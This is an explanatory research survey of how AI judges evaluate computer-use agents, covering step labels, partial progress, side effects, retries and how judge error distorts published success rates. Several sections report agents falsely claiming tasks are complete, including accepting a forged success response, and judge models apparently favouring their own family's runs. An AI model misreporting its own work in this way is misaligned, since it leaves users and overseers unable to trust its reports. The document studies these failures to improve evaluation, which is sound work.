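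Third-party websites are harder to inspect. A judge checking the restaurant booking from the start of this report can't query the booking company's database, but it might open the reservations page if the user is still logged in, or look for a confirmation email. Even on WebArena-Verified, where researchers host the websites themselves, the trained judge could only browse the pages, and it agreed with the scripts on 62.8% of runs.

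Judges in research tests often have more access than deployed judges would. In the AndroidWorld test, VeriCUA had administrator rights on the simulated phone and could read every data store that the benchmark's scripts could read. Users may not want a deployed judge to search their private files. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that can always read the recorded evidence but needs authorisation to inspect the live workspace.

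### When checking changes the result

A judge that operates the machine can alter what it is meant to check. Closing a window might discard an unsaved edit, and answering a prompt might save it. Wang, Lu and colleagues instruct their inspecting model not to finish or repair the agent's task, but the model could still click the wrong button.

VeriCUA enforces the restriction in software. It permits only a fixed set of read operations and compares a digital fingerprint of the stored data before and after each check. Even reading the clipboard disturbs the phone's screen, so VeriCUA does that last. Cui and colleagues instead used a prompt and a second model to block changes when they ran several checks on one machine. They recommend running such judges in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

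Tests of a judge can miss errors caused by its own changes to the machine. Shi, Wu and colleagues ran the benchmark's script after their judge had inspected the machine and treated the script's result as the correct answer. This ensured that the script and the judge assessed the same state, but if the judge had accidentally completed an unfinished task and then accepted it, its verdict would have counted as correct. Running the script on a copy of the machine saved before the inspection would reveal the mistake.

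## Judging steps, partial progress and side effects

A developer can't learn from an outcome verdict on the restaurant booking which click chose the wrong day, how far the agent got, or whether it also signed the user up for a newsletter. Researchers have tested judges on such questions, and the judges mostly agree with people less than they do on outcomes. The main exception is judging whether the agent finished a particular part of the task.

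### Why a single step is hard to label

For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. An action is correct if it makes success more likely:

$$P(\text{success} \mid o_{i+1}) > P(\text{success} \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the screen before the action and $o_{i+1}$ the screen after it. An action is wrong if it lowers the probability of success and redundant if it leaves that probability unchanged. Nobody can observe these probabilities, and they depend on the agent, since a strong agent may recover from a click that would make a weaker one fail. The team left out most redundant actions because they do less harm and are harder to identify reliably.

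Suppose the agent selects Saturday on the booking page, notices the mistake and changes it to Friday. Under the rule above, selecting Saturday was wrong because the agent had to undo it. In CUAStepBench, a benchmark described below, the click would count as correct because no later step used the wrong date. In *OSWorld-Pro*, it would probably count as a step that made no progress. If the agent never notices the mistake, CUAStepBench would count the click as an error too, so an annotator has to read the rest of the run before labelling it.

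A task can also be completed in several valid ways. One agent might find restaurants on a map and another on a booking site, so a judge can't score steps just by comparing them with one reference solution.

The team labelled 346 key actions, 182 good and 164 bad. It looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. Its method of accepting only unanimous verdicts was right on 81.7% of the actions it accepted and 85.1% of those it rejected, both about 8 points lower than for whole runs. Some of that drop may be because the team deliberately chose actions that were easy to misjudge.

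### Four questions about every step

For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which depend on earlier ones. The judge reads a whole run in one request and answers up to four questions about each step:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible? It isn't if, for example, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist.
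3. Does the step make progress on the subgoal?
4. Does the step complete it?

The researchers score each answer only if the judge got the previous one right. They use macro-F1, which for a yes-or-no question is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

The 67,264 human labels are unusually consistent. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's work, and the kappas in the last column measure how well the two agreed. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models tested, run at its highest reasoning setting.

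| Question | Judge's macro-F1 | Human macro-F1 | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 97.0% | 98.4% | 0.987 |
| Feasible | 61.9% | 91.6% | 0.847 |
| Progress | 74.7% | 94.1% | 0.869 |
| Completed | 94.3% | 97.6% | 0.940 |

These kappas are much higher than the 0.57 that Rosset and colleagues report between two people judging the outcomes of web runs. Clear instructions and small, well-defined subgoals probably helped. Because the annotators agreed so closely, inconsistent labels can't explain most of the gap between the judge and people on feasibility and progress.

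The judge overestimated feasibility. People considered the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in only 5.1%, so it could have caught at most a third of the infeasible subgoals. A judge that always answered "feasible" would have a macro-F1 of about 46%. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning turned off, the same model answered "infeasible" in 9.7% of cases and scored 67.5%.

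Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions are more subjective. An option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug could reasonably count as progress or not.

Completion is easier to judge, perhaps because a finished subgoal more often leaves a visible result. By the end of a run, the judge had correctly identified whether the agent completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 91.2% and cost about $15 for the whole set instead of $250. All the model results come from one family because the other models the team tried couldn't handle requests with hundreds of screenshots.

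### What partial progress reveals about agents

The team then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 14 agents. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its 83.4% success rate on OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, but with 305 tasks a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

The *OSWorld-Pro* tasks are harder than those in OSWorld. They use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34, and some run on less common versions of Linux. In addition, a model rather than a script scores them. For both reasons, the gap between 75.7% and 83.4% doesn't measure how many failures an outcome check overlooks.

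The judge's errors can also add up over a task. If it were right on 94.1% of subgoals and its errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right only 58% of the time. Its accuracy on whole tasks is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs and some don't change the verdict on whether the agent completed everything. Still, task scores are less certain than the agreement on individual subgoals suggests.

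Partial progress separates agents that have similar outcome scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks in full, about the same as Claude Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6%. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it was typically much closer to the end of the task. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, it would have left about 27% of the subgoals unfinished on the tasks it didn't complete, compared with about 59% for Claude Opus 5.

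An obvious weakness of this comparison is that GPT-5.6 Sol was judging itself. Wang and colleagues were reassured that it ranked itself below four Claude models on completed tasks. On completed subgoals, however, it ranked all three GPT-5.6 models above every Claude model. This may reflect bias towards its own model family or a real difference in how many subgoals the models completed. The same judge rated a larger share of the Claude models' steps as making progress, which is some evidence against bias.

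Step judgments can also suggest what a developer should fix. Only 39.0% of the clicks by the open model Minimax M3 made progress, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Minimax M3 often missed the button it was aiming for. More accurate pointing would help it more than better planning of those clicks. The judge's macro-F1 on progress is 74.7%, so small differences between agents mean little, but this difference is large.

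An outcome verdict also does not reflect wasted steps, which would matter to a user who pays for each one. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. When a subgoal was infeasible, Claude Opus 5 stopped trying after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8.

Even successful runs contain steps that an agent shouldn't learn from. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found that a large share of the steps strong agents take are incorrect or suboptimal, so it filters training data by step instead of keeping or discarding whole runs.

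GUIDE, a judge by Zhai and colleagues, divides runs into subtasks, lists the problematic steps and suggests a correction for each. A model-based check rated 99.4% of its subtasks usable. This result supports how GUIDE divides runs, but not necessarily its explanations of what went wrong.

### Finding the steps that went wrong

*SeekJudge* introduces CUAStepBench, which tests whether a judge can find the faulty steps in a run. It has 278 runs in 177 applications, with a human label on each of 5,634 steps. A step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. About 500 steps meet that definition.

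SeekJudge, the judge from the same paper, works in four stages, which can all use the same model:

1. For each step, it compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes down what changed.
2. It identifies what the agent clicked, since an action log may contain only coordinates.
3. It reads the resulting text timeline, chooses a screenshot that might settle an open question, and writes the question.
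4. A separate call answers the question from that screenshot alone. The judge can repeat the last two stages for up to eight rounds.

It then puts every step into one of nine classes. Three count as errors: a wrong action whose result persists, a pointless repetition, and a false claim that the task is complete. The other six, which include detours and corrections of earlier mistakes, count as correct.

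| Judge | Flagged steps that were errors | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge-9B, a small trained version | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5 mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

The best judge missed more than half of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged as errors were correct. Its accuracy works out to about 91%, the same as a judge would get by marking every step correct. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* therefore reports F1 for error steps as well as accuracy.

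A judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 16%, slightly higher than OS-Themis's. But OS-Themis and CUAJudge weren't designed to label steps, so the researchers had to add SeekJudge's step prompt to both.

The best step judge had an F1 of 74.9% on outcomes and 45.7% on steps, but this gap exaggerates the difference between the two tasks. Slightly more than half of the runs succeeded, so accepting every run would already give an outcome F1 of about 69%. Relative to a simple baseline for each task, the judge did no worse on steps than on outcomes. Its step labels are still too unreliable for developers to use without checking.

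Some false alarms may come from how the classes map to the human labels. A pointless repetition counts as an error under the judge's classes, but a person following the benchmark's definition would accept it if it did no harm. The paper reports that an independent expert scored 82.2% on outcomes but gives no human score for steps, so it's unclear how high a judge could reasonably score on them.

Asking rounds of questions about individual screenshots helped the judge more on steps than on outcomes. Without them, F1 fell from 45.7% to 38.7% on steps, but only from 74.9% to 72.6% on outcomes. This may be because a judge can infer the outcome from the timeline, but more often needs a detail from one screen to find the faulty step.

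### Grading runs that succeeded

In *OSReward-Multi*, Sun and colleagues asked how well the agent did the task in successful runs. People rated each of 440 such runs 0, 0.5 or 1 for alignment (how well the actions matched the intent of the task) and for efficiency (how few steps the agent wasted). The judges rated the runs on the same two measures.

The team reports macro-recall, the share of runs at each level that a judge rates correctly, averaged over the levels. It also reports AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a better run above a worse one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

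| Judge | Efficiency | Alignment | Mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.2% | 58.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.7% | 52.9% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.6% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.4% | 47.6% | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 50.6% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about 90% accurate on outcomes but averaged only in the low sixties on these ratings. Alignment was the harder of the two to rate. Wasted steps are easier to see in the record than a mismatch between an action and what the user wanted. People used only the levels 0.5 and 1 for alignment, so a judge that always answered 1 would score 50%. Most of the judges did little better, and they gave nearly every run the top rating.

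Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are better at ranking runs than at grading them, so adjusting the cut-offs between ratings could help. The evidence is modest, because AUC was at most 5 points higher than macro-recall for the judges in the table, and the two measures aren't on the same scale. Even GPT-5.5 would put two runs of different quality in the wrong order about a third of the time.

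### Side effects and loops

*AgentRewardBench* labels side effects separately from success. A side effect is an unrequested change, such as an extra item left in a shopping cart. The benchmark also labels loops, in which an agent repeats actions unnecessarily.

Subramanian tested judges on both labels in the 292 runs described earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (with and without reasoning) had F1 scores of 27% to 34% for side effects and 84% to 90% for loops.

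Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so one or two cases could change the ranking of the judges. A high F1 is also harder to reach when a fault is rare. But side effects and loops also differ in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a fault is. The small judge Kev-4B scored 0.930 for loops and 0.617 for side effects, where 0.5 is chance level. It never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it reported none.

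A judge can recognise a loop without knowing much about the task, because the same few actions repeat in the action log. But a side effect may come from a single action that looks like all the others, so the judge has to compare each action with what the user asked for and work out whether its effect lasted.

These judges also saw no screenshots, and the text of the final page might not show an item added to the cart 20 steps earlier. Screenshots would probably help but may not be enough, since the judges in *AgentHorizon* rarely identified side effects correctly even when they could open any screenshot.

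## Agents that check whether their own task is complete

Most of the judges described so far evaluate a run after it has ended. An agent has to make a similar judgment during the run, deciding after each action whether to continue, stop and declare the task complete, or stop and report that it can't finish.

An agent can decide on its own whether its task is complete, or a separate judge can review that decision and send the agent back to work. A developer can also run several attempts and have a judge pick the best one.

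### Stopping too early

*JarvisGUI* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several devices, gives a typical example of a false completion claim. The agent had to turn every line of a document into a bulleted list. It selected only some of the lines, bulleted them correctly and judged the task complete.

In *VLAA-GUI*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) counted false claims of completion on OSWorld. With its completion checks switched off, their agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 110 of 361 tasks and declared 105 of those complete. About 30% of all its completion claims were therefore false according to the benchmark's scripts. The true share is probably lower. If 21% of the recorded failures were really successes, as Cui and colleagues found for another agent, about 24% of the claims would be false.

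Other systems also report success when they have failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) describes a system that divides desktop work among several agents. The system reported success in 111 of its 125 failed runs. In the other 14, it either reported failure or ran out of allowed steps or time.

Agents make more false claims when a website misleads them. Yin, Guan and colleagues (*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, 2026) altered websites in ways that a competent user could notice and work around. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success response, although the server had stored nothing. The model declared the run finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status.

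On the altered sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that each of six agents declared finished had failed. Four of the agents declared almost every run finished. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had still failed.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Yin and colleagues designed the sites to cause trouble. On the unaltered sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks. If it declared nearly every run finished there too, about 28% of those claims were false, close to the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on desktops.

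### Continuing after success, and reporting failure

An agent can also finish a task without recognising that it has. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, calls it a "termination miss" when an agent has produced its final answer but keeps reasoning or using tools. This wastes steps, and the agent might also undo its own work or book a restaurant table twice.

Agents can fail to recognize that a task is complete, but researchers have measured this error much less than false claims of completion. The OSWorld figures from Han and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many successful runs ended without a completion claim. For the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, it was about 11 of 251 successful runs, or 4%, and for Gemini 3 Flash, about 14 of 250. In some of these runs, the agent probably reported correctly that the task was impossible, such as switching GIMP to a colour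 mode it doesn't support. But the estimate misses agents that kept working for a while before declaring success, and agents that spoiled a finished task.

Agents rarely report failure, even when they should. On the infeasible tasks in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional Windows work, GPT-5.2 succeeded only 25% of the time. The UiPath agent scored high on these tasks despite doing poorly on ordinary ones, because it often considered tasks incomplete. A high score on infeasible tasks is therefore only meaningful if the agent also does well on feasible ones.

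The usual benchmarks may hide this weakness. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) points out that most of them assume the agent can carry out the instruction, and they measure whether it eventually does.

### What counts as checking

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through typed commands, counts a check only if the agent has a candidate result and then gathers outside evidence about at least one requirement. Opening the saved file or running the finished program counts, but writing "the file looks correct" or announcing completion doesn't. For agents that use a graphical interface, the equivalent might be reopening a settings page or reloading an order.

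*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that agents tend to trust visible feedback and stop without verifying that the program saved their changes.

*RUIBench* (2026) has more detailed figures, though for coding agents that control robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and OpenAI's Codex ended 70.9% that way. They made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. The agents usually had the evidence they needed to recognise their failure but didn't use it. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames they had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

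In another *RUIBench* test, telling an agent which of its actions had failed only slightly lowered the share of failed attempts in which the agent claimed to have completed the task, from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatically retrying the failed actions lowered it to 75.0% but did not increase task success. A task can remain unfinished even when every action works as intended, such as when an agent correctly adds bullets to only half of a document.

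### Feedback from a judge

A second model call can review the result before the run ends. Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested a simple version on macOS. They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in applications, 1,260 in all, and had people label whether three agents completed them. A judge model read the instruction and the final screenshot, then gave a verdict with an explanation. If the verdict was "incomplete", the agent received the explanation and continued from the current screen.

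The judges were the same five older models that *CUAAudit* later used. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%, depending on the judge and the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 69% to 73%. One retry after feedback raised the agents' success rate by an average of 27% in relative terms, so an agent that completed 40% of its tasks would reach about 51%.

A judge this inaccurate can still help, because accepting a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off than having no judge, and rejecting a successful one mostly adds extra steps. But the comparison did not include agents that retried without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from more time on the task.

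Andrade and colleagues ran a more controlled test. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the agent and the judge, with a limit of 30 steps. The judge intervened only when the agent tried to stop, adding written feedback to the agent's context if it judged the task incomplete. On OSWorld, the same judge supervised UI-TARS-1.5, which had up to 50 steps. It checked progress every five steps because the agent could quickly get into situations that were hard to recover from.

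| | Success on VisualWebArena | Success on OSWorld | Tokens used on VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% | 1× |
| With an ordinary judge | 46% | 24% | 1.5× |
| With self-grounded verification | 54% | 27% | 2.2× |

The ordinary judge barely helped because it approved flawed behaviour on 30% of the VisualWebArena tasks, so the agent stopped when it should have continued.

Self-grounded verification, in which the judge first describes how to do the task, improved results on about 10% of the tasks. The judge also wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of the tasks. In most of those cases the agent still succeeded, sometimes after checking details it had skipped, but 0.8% of all tasks, or about one in nine of those wrongly rejected, changed from success to failure. That loss is reasonable given the net gain of 9 percentage points. Wrong rejections would do more harm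 in tasks where extra actions can't be undone, such as sending payments.

### When a strict judge costs too much

Han and colleagues combined an agent's own check with a separate judge. The agent writes one to three success criteria that it could confirm on the screen, then reviews them at every step. When it judges that all of them are met, a second call to the same model reviews the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps. The run ends as a success only if both checks pass.

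The judge is deliberately strict. It requires visible evidence that a file was saved or a message sent, and the program overrides the judge when it accepts a task but mentions doubts or missing steps. *CANDID* (2026), another desktop agent, uses a nearly identical judge. When the judge rejects the agent's attempt to stop, *CANDID* treats the attempt as a pause and tells the agent what is missing.

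In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the user wanted a presentation's slide numbers in red. The agent changed one master slide, the template that controls the others, and tried to stop. The judge rejected the attempt because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. After searching for instructions, the agent found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected its next attempt to stop and accepted the work only after the agent saved the file.

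The results depended on the model and the number of steps allowed. Each cell shows the result without the checks, then with them.

| Agent model, step limit | False completion claims | Completion claims that were correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 | 105 → 91 | 69.6% → 73.5% | 68.8% → 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 102 → 100 | 69.8% → 70.3% | 67.3% → 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 97 → 72 | 70.6% → 74.6% | 66.0% → 63.1% |
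| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 | 63 → 28 | 75.5% → 84.3% | about 54% → 43.2% |

With a limit of 15 steps, the checks cut Gemini 3 Flash's false claims by more than half, but its task completion rate also fell by 11 points because checking used up steps it needed for the work. A user who would otherwise have to inspect every result might still prefer an agent that completes fewer tasks but makes fewer false claims.

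Even with 100 steps, most failures ended with the agent falsely claiming success. Some of these were probably successes that the scripts rejected, and others involved file contents not shown on the screen. A judge that reads only the screen would probably also accept the forged success messages that Yin and colleagues used. To catch those, the agent or the judge has to inspect the stored data or take another action, such as reopening the order page.

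The checks also require many more model calls. On a subset of 60 tasks, adding them to a basic version of the agent raised the average from 28 calls per task to at least 89. The success rate rose from 65.1% to 67.2%, a difference of only one or two tasks.

### Retrying with a perfect checker

A judge can also help between attempts. In another experiment by Andrade and colleagues, the agent finished an attempt on VisualWebArena, received the judge's verdict and wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. It then started the task again with its earlier reflections in its context. The model's weights did not change.

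To find the most this method could achieve, the team replaced the judge with the benchmark's corrected scripts, whose verdicts are nearly perfect. The success rate then rose by up to 21 points after three rounds. Self-grounded verification raised it by up to 10.4 points. With the ordinary judge, the agent improved very little and soon stopped improving, because when a judge approves about half of the failures, the agent has no reason to change its approach on those tasks.

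The 21 points are an upper limit only for this agent and this way of reflecting. An agent that drew better lessons from its failures could gain more. Outside a benchmark, a second attempt may be impossible, because the agent can't return to a clean state after, for example, sending an email.

### Choosing among several attempts

The same agent often succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on the next, so ten attempts are more likely to include a success than one. Running the attempts side by side lets a judge compare them. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. For each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after it and describes what changed. For clicks and drags, the model also receives a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of that area. The judge then reads the descriptions for all the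 attempts, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

On OSWorld, choosing from ten attempts raised the success rate of a GPT-5 agent from 62.6% to 69.9%, and that of a weaker GPT-5 mini agent from 49.8% to 60.2%. The improvement depended on comparing the attempts with each other. When a version of WebJudge scored the same GPT-5 mini attempts one at a time and the program kept the highest score, the success rate was only 50.4%. One likely reason is that a lenient judge gives many attempts the same high score, so the program has little basis for choosing among them. The descriptions also helped, as the comparing judge reached only 56.0% with screenshots alone.

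On 159 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded and others failed. According to the scripts, the judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks. People then reviewed the 35 or so choices that the scripts had marked wrong and found only 12 real mistakes, which raised the figure to 92.8%. They didn't review the choices marked correct, so their corrections could only raise the figure.

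A more varied set of attempts doesn't always lead the judge to a better choice. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, and the judge's choice succeeded on 71.6%. With one attempt from each of four models, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.5%, but the judge's choice succeeded on only 68.4%. The extra models added a few successes but also gave the judge more weak attempts to choose by mistake.

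Cost is another limit. A single GPT-5 attempt cost about $0.72, so ten cost about $7.20 before any judging, and the final comparison added about $0.03. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that when the total number of steps was small, a single agent did better than several agents sharing those steps.

The attempts also have to be independent, which usually means running each one on its own copy of the machine, but this doesn't help when they use the same online service. Ten agents asked to book a table might make ten reservations, and later agents could find the restaurant full because of the earlier bookings. A judge that must pick one attempt will also do so even if all of them failed, so the user still doesn't know whether the task is complete.

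### Agents that collect proof

An agent can learn to show that it has finished, so that a judge doesn't have to search the record. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to end each task by submitting evidence. Each piece of evidence is an action and the screen state that followed it. The agent chooses which steps to submit but can't rewrite them, and the judge sees only those steps and a closing message.

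If the record contains no good proof, the agent can take another action to produce some. For example, after installing a browser extension, it might look for the new icon in the toolbar, because a closed dialog doesn't prove the installation worked. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task on average.

With the new method, Qwen3-8B's success rate on the 138 test tasks rose from 10.1% to 36.2%. It reached 19.6% after learning from an existing set of demonstrations without evidence gathering. The new method also used different demonstrations and a further stage of training, so the evidence requirement may not explain the whole difference. Another language model scored the results, and the agents read text descriptions of the screen instead of screenshots.

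Letting the agent choose the evidence is also a risk. It might submit the step where a switch turned on but omit a later step where it accidentally turned the switch off. The submitted evidence would be true, but the task would have failed. A judge could guard against this by always checking the final state as well.

### Does a model favour its own runs?

A model that checks its own work might be too lenient because it favours its own output. Researchers have measured this bias mainly on other tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models rated their own written answers higher than the reference judgments did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every vision-language model it tested, though little in GPT-4o. Neither result covers computer-use runs, where much of the record consists of screenshots and clicks.

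In the WebVoyager comparison by He and colleagues, every judge scored its own model's agent highest. Claude's acceptance rate was about 9 points above GPT-4V's on the Claude agent's runs, but at most about 2 points above it on the GPT-4V agent's runs. If Claude were simply a more lenient judge, its lead would have been similar on both sets. The remaining difference of about 7 points suggests some favouritism, but the comparison uses acceptance rates rather than errors against human labels, so Claude may instead have recognised valid solutions that GPT-4V missed.

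A better test would have two models each judge their own failed runs and the other's, with human labels for all of them. It would also need to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its context, because an agent decides to stop at the end of a long context full of its own plans, while a separate judge starts without that context, even if both use the same model.

Favouritism can't fully explain leniency, since Andrade and colleagues found leniency even when the agent and the judge came from different companies. An agent can also get useful feedback from its own model. In their VisualWebArena trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own work with and without first describing the task, and describing it first increased the gain from 1 point to 9.

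## How the choice of judge changes published success rates

When a benchmark relies on a judge, the judge's mistakes can leave the measured success rate far from the true one. Two judges can also give very different rates for the same runs.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

As before, $s$ is the share of runs that truly succeeded, $r$ the judge's success recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share $r$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, so the reported success rate $q$ is

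$$q = s\,r + (1-s)\,f$$

Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks. In tests by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of successes and 45% of failures. With this judge, the agent's measured success rate would be 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 59.7%, about twice the true rate. In *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures, which would give a measured rate of 0.30 × 0.911 + 0.70 × 0.111 = 35.1%. The two judges accept almost the same share of successes, so nearly all of the difference comes from accepted failures.

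| True success rate | Reported by the first judge | Reported by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 15% |
| 30% | 60% | 35% |
| 60% | 74% | 59% |
| 90% | 89% | 83% |

A lenient judge also hides progress. When the true rate rises from 30% to 60%, the first judge's figure rises by only 15 points.

The second judge overstates the success rates of agents whose true rate is below about 56% and understates the rates of those above it. A judge whose errors cancel out on today's agents will therefore not stay accurate as agents improve. Browser Use's *Our browser agent evaluation system* describes a judge that matched 87% of human labels and was "unbiased when wrong", and the company relies on many repeated runs to reduce the remaining error. But if the judge correctly labeled 87% of successes and 87% of failures, its errors would cancel out only at a true success rate of 50%. An agent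 that completed 80% of its tasks would score about 72%, and repeating the test would not correct the difference.

### Correcting a reported rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$s = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

For the first judge above, (0.597 − 0.45) / (0.94 − 0.45) recovers the true success rate of 30%. The correction magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates, especially for a lenient judge. If researchers estimated the first judge's false-positive rate from 100 failed runs, chance alone could move that estimate by about 10 points either way and the corrected success rate by about 14. For the second judge, the corrected rate would move by about 5 points.

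Checking more runs reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't help if the judge's error rates were measured on a different agent, because a judge may catch most of one agent's failures and miss half of another's.

### The same runs under a stricter judge

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with three web benchmarks' own judges on runs by Fara-7B and GPT-5. For each agent, they scored about 600 runs each on WebVoyager and WebTailBench, the source of their 140 in-house runs, and just under 300 on Online-Mind2Web. The last column shows the share of the Universal Verifier's rejected runs that the benchmark's judge accepted.

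| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's judge | Universal Verifier | Rejected runs that the benchmark's judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% |

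GPT-5 stayed ahead on every benchmark, but its lead grew from 16 points to 33 on WebVoyager and shrank from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench.

The Online-Mind2Web rows show how correcting a score for judge error can make it worse. Measured against the Universal Verifier, the benchmark's judge had a success recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 23% on Fara-7B's runs. Using those rates to correct GPT-5's score of 62.0% would raise it to 65%, although the Universal Verifier gave GPT-5 only 48.6%.

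Some of the drop on WebTailBench may come from a different definition of success. Fara-7B passed the Universal Verifier's process score on 39.6% of runs and GPT-5 on 63.5%, almost the same as the benchmark's own figures. Even so, the two judges disagreed on about a quarter of the individual runs.

The Universal Verifier rejected almost a third of the runs that people counted as successes, so its lower figures aren't the true rates either. It must have rejected a smaller share of GPT-5's successes on WebVoyager, because correcting the 71.0% figure for a loss of almost a third would give a success rate above 100%.

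There is a better basis for correcting Fara-7B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web, because people labelled 106 of the agent's runs on that benchmark. Correcting the 15.8% rate with the labels they gave before reading the judge's reasoning raises it to about 32%, the same as the rate from the benchmark's own judge. Using the labels they gave afterwards raises it to about 19%. Both estimates rest on few runs, but they suggest that the choice of human labels can matter as much as the choice of judge.

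### Human ratings on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people label every run. Browser Use's agent completed 30.0% of these tasks, compared with a reported 89% on WebVoyager. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%, compared with 87% on WebVoyager. Four of the six agents scored about 30%, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

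The WebVoyager judge's leniency explains only part of this gap, because the new tasks were also harder. The team wrote a basic agent that searched Google and opened one result. People rated it successful on 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

The rules for running a test also affect success rates. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revised version of the WebVoyager benchmark, standardises how testers write the tasks, handle failures and label the results. Operator scored 68.6% on it, down from the earlier 87%. Annotators agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

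Xue and colleagues also scored the Online-Mind2Web runs with WebJudge, which selects the relevant screenshots before giving a verdict:

| Agent | People | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
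| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
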